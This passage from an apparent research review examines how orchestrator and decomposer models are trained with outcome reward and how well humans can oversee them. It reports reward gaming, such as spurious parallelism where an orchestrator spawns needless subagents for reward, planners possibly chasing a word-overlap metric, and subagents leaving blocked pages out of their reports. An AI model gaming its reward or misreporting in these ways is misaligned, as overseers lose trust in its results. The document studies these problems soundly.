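*LM²* (Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty, 2024), a later system, gives the decomposer feedback on each subquestion. A third model, the verifier, classifies the solver's answer to each one. The decomposer earns 1 point if the answer has no mistake. It loses 0.2 if the solver misunderstood the subquestion, because the subquestion may have been unclear or too hard, but only 0.05 if the solver made an arithmetic mistake. These scores help locate a fault, but the verifier is a trained model that can be wrong, and an easy subquestion earns the full point even if it contributes nothing to the final answer.

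### Training one model to direct many

Newer systems train one model, the orchestrator, to assign work to other models, called subagents, that can search the web and use tools. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found only one company, Moonshot AI, that publicly describes using reinforcement learning to train its orchestrator. Moonshot AI explains its method in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

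Kimi K2.5 can create and run up to 100 subagents at once. Training changes only the orchestrator's weights. The subagents are frozen copies of an earlier version of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as outside information. Moonshot chose this setup partly because of the credit assignment problem.

The reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures how well the system did the whole task. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Without it, training tends to settle on an orchestrator that does everything itself, without testing whether splitting the work would help.

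But an orchestrator can earn r_parallel by creating subagents that have nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism" and added r_finish, which rewards subtasks that subagents complete, to prevent it. An example with invented scores shows how the terms interact when λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.3:

| What the orchestrator does | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Reward without r_finish | Full reward |
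|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Creates 4 useful subagents, and all finish | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Creates 20 needless subagents, and 2 finish | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Adding r_finish gives the useful split the highest reward, which would otherwise go to the 20 needless subagents. But if those subagents had trivial subtasks and finished them all, the full reward would be 1.20, the highest of all. Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that only r_perf counts by the end. In the example, the useful split then has the highest reward, 0.7.

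Moonshot also limits the time a task may take, measured in critical steps. For each stage, this measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask evenly between two subagents, at 15 steps each, reduces the count to 16. The survey describes the measure as penalizing padded work, but adding a needless subagent that takes 5 steps to the original stage leaves the count at 31.

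On searches that involve collecting many items, Kimi K2.5 scored 79.0% with subagents and 72.8% as a single agent. The score combines the share of the right items it found with the share of its items that were right. With subagents, it was also up to 4.5 times as fast. These figures show the benefit of having subagents, but not how much of it came from training the orchestrator, because they don't include an untrained orchestrator with the same subagents.

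### A trained plan against an untrained one

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with much smaller models in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. A frozen Qwen2.5-7B search agent with access to Wikipedia answered 6,125 questions from seven collections. In one condition, a second model, Qwen3-8B, first wrote a plan that divided the question into smaller goals. The researchers tested this planner before and after reinforcement learning with a reward based on the search agent's final answer.

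They used the same method to train a steering model, which monitors the search and sometimes writes a note about what to do next. For example, in one search the agent found the actress it needed at once but then ran three more queries about the same film. The steering model can write a note directing the agent to move on. It resembles the robot's decomposer, which also chose each instruction based on what had just happened.

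Shen and colleagues scored the answers in two ways:

| Help for the search agent | Word overlap with the reference answer | Answers that a language model judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 47.1% |
| Untrained plan | 43.7 | 49.4% |
| Trained plan | 45.9 | 48.3% |
| Untrained steering | 44.5 | 48.7% |
| Trained steering | 49.4 | 53.9% |

Training raised the plans' word-overlap score by about 2 points but lowered the score the language model gave them by about 1 point. Shen and colleagues write that the two measures show the same trend, which is true of steering but not of planning.

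One possible explanation is that the training reward was itself based on word overlap. If the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" scores 0.67, though a reasonable judge would accept it. A planner could therefore earn more reward by getting the agent to phrase its answers more like the references. More than half of the gain in overlap came from one of the seven collections. The differences are small enough that some may be due to chance, but the experiment gives little reason to think that outcome reward produced better plans.

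For steering, by contrast, training added about 5 points on both measures, with roughly one note per question. The trained steering model also raised word overlap by 6 to 16 points for three search agents it had never worked with. So the outcome reward seems to have been better at teaching the model to react to a search in progress than to plan one. This may not hold for larger models or for tasks where the agent can't recover from a bad start.

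### What gets lost between the models

A good list of subtasks can still fail if the orchestrator words them badly or the answers come back incomplete. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) studied this with tasks that are very easy to split, such as finding the publication years of five books. Each book is a separate subtask that doesn't depend on the others.

They tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each model worked either as a single agent with web search or as an orchestrator that had to send each subtask to another copy of itself. Only the copies could search, and the orchestrator saw only their final answers. Some questions concerned facts from before the models' training data ended, and others concerned later facts:

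| Set-up | Accuracy on earlier facts | Accuracy on later facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no search | 53% | 1% |
| One model with search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |

Delegation gave no overall advantage on earlier facts and lowered accuracy by about 10 points on later ones. In the worst case, GPT-5's accuracy on economic growth rates for 2025 fell from 89% as a single agent to 35% when it had to delegate.

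Some of the losses occurred when the orchestrator added its own details to a subtask before passing it to a subagent. One task asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 had not seen the book in training, and it asked its subagent about a song with the same title. The subagent gave the song's correct release year, 2015, which was wrong for the novel. When GPT-5 delegated questions about new books and stated what kind of work the title was, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time.

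Accuracy was also lost when subagents reported back to the orchestrator. When a website blocked a page, a single agent could see the error and look elsewhere, and it got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation. The subagent often did not mention the blocked page, so the orchestrator might send another subagent to the same site. Orchestrators also sometimes rejected correct answers. In one case, a subagent correctly reported that a book had come out in 2016, but the orchestrator rejected this because it remembered 2022.

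Prompting did not reliably fix these problems. When Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report blocked pages, GPT-5's accuracy on growth rates when forced to delegate rose from 35% to 44%, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 73% to 64%. They suggest that targeted training might work better.

They did not train an orchestrator, so it is unclear how much an outcome reward would help. The reward should discourage an orchestrator from adding false details, since these lead to wrong answers. It may be less effective against unreported errors if the subagents stay frozen, as they do in Kimi K2.5's training. Frozen subagents could not learn to list their failed searches unprompted, though the orchestrator could learn to ask for the list.

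### Cost and coverage

Outcome reward is much cheaper per result than human feedback. Shen and colleagues' steering model trained for 300 rounds on 64 tasks per round, and the search agent could continue the search on each task up to 60 times from various points, which allows for more than a million results. Paying people for that many half-hour repairs at the programming study's rate would cost about $17 million.

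However, that study needed far fewer results, and its examples included written critiques. A right or wrong answer doesn't show what was bad about a split, so the model has to learn this from many attempts. Outcome reward also relies on work people did earlier. They wrote the answer keys, and Juneja and colleagues needed worked solutions as well.

Outcome reward can't be used where nobody can check the result, as with a policy report. This is an argument for only some kinds of human feedback. Measured assistive value also relied on unit tests, so it covers roughly the same tasks as outcome reward. Ratings and corrections need no automatic check, but ratings were often a poor guide to usefulness. A developer could train a reward model on ratings of the final result and use its scores as the outcome, but this would bring back the incentive to produce work that merely looks good.

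### Can a person follow the split?

None of the studies described here measures whether people can follow how a model trained on outcome reward splits a task. Juneja and colleagues, Moonshot, and Shen and colleagues all report how well the models did, and Moonshot also reports their speed. None of them gave people the resulting subtasks and asked them to find an error.

There is reason to expect the splits to vary. Juneja and colleagues' decomposer writes short questions in ordinary language, and two parts of its reward favour reasoning that resembles a worked solution, so its splits may well be readable. But the solver sees the original question again at the end and can answer it without relying on the subanswers, so someone who checked every subanswer might be checking steps that had little effect on the final answer.

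Kimi K2.5's reward has no term for whether a person can understand the work, and the number of steps alone would make the work hard to check. One task can involve 1,500 tool calls, which would take 25 hours to read at a minute each. According to the survey, the next version, K2.6, extends this to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. A person could instead read just the list of subtasks and the subagents' answers, but *Lost in Delegation* found that those answers can leave out the errors that matter.

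A split that works well for a model may also work poorly for people. In the study of step-by-step plans, a GPT-4o agent's success only roughly predicted which plan helped people more. Those plans came from prompted models, and a decomposer trained on a model's success could move further from what people need.

A direct test would not be very expensive. A researcher could use the same questions and solver, produce splits with the decomposer before and after outcome training, and plant one wrong subanswer in each split. People would then have a fixed time to find each error. If they found fewer errors in the outcome-trained decomposer's splits, the training would have improved the model's accuracy but made the model harder for people to oversee.
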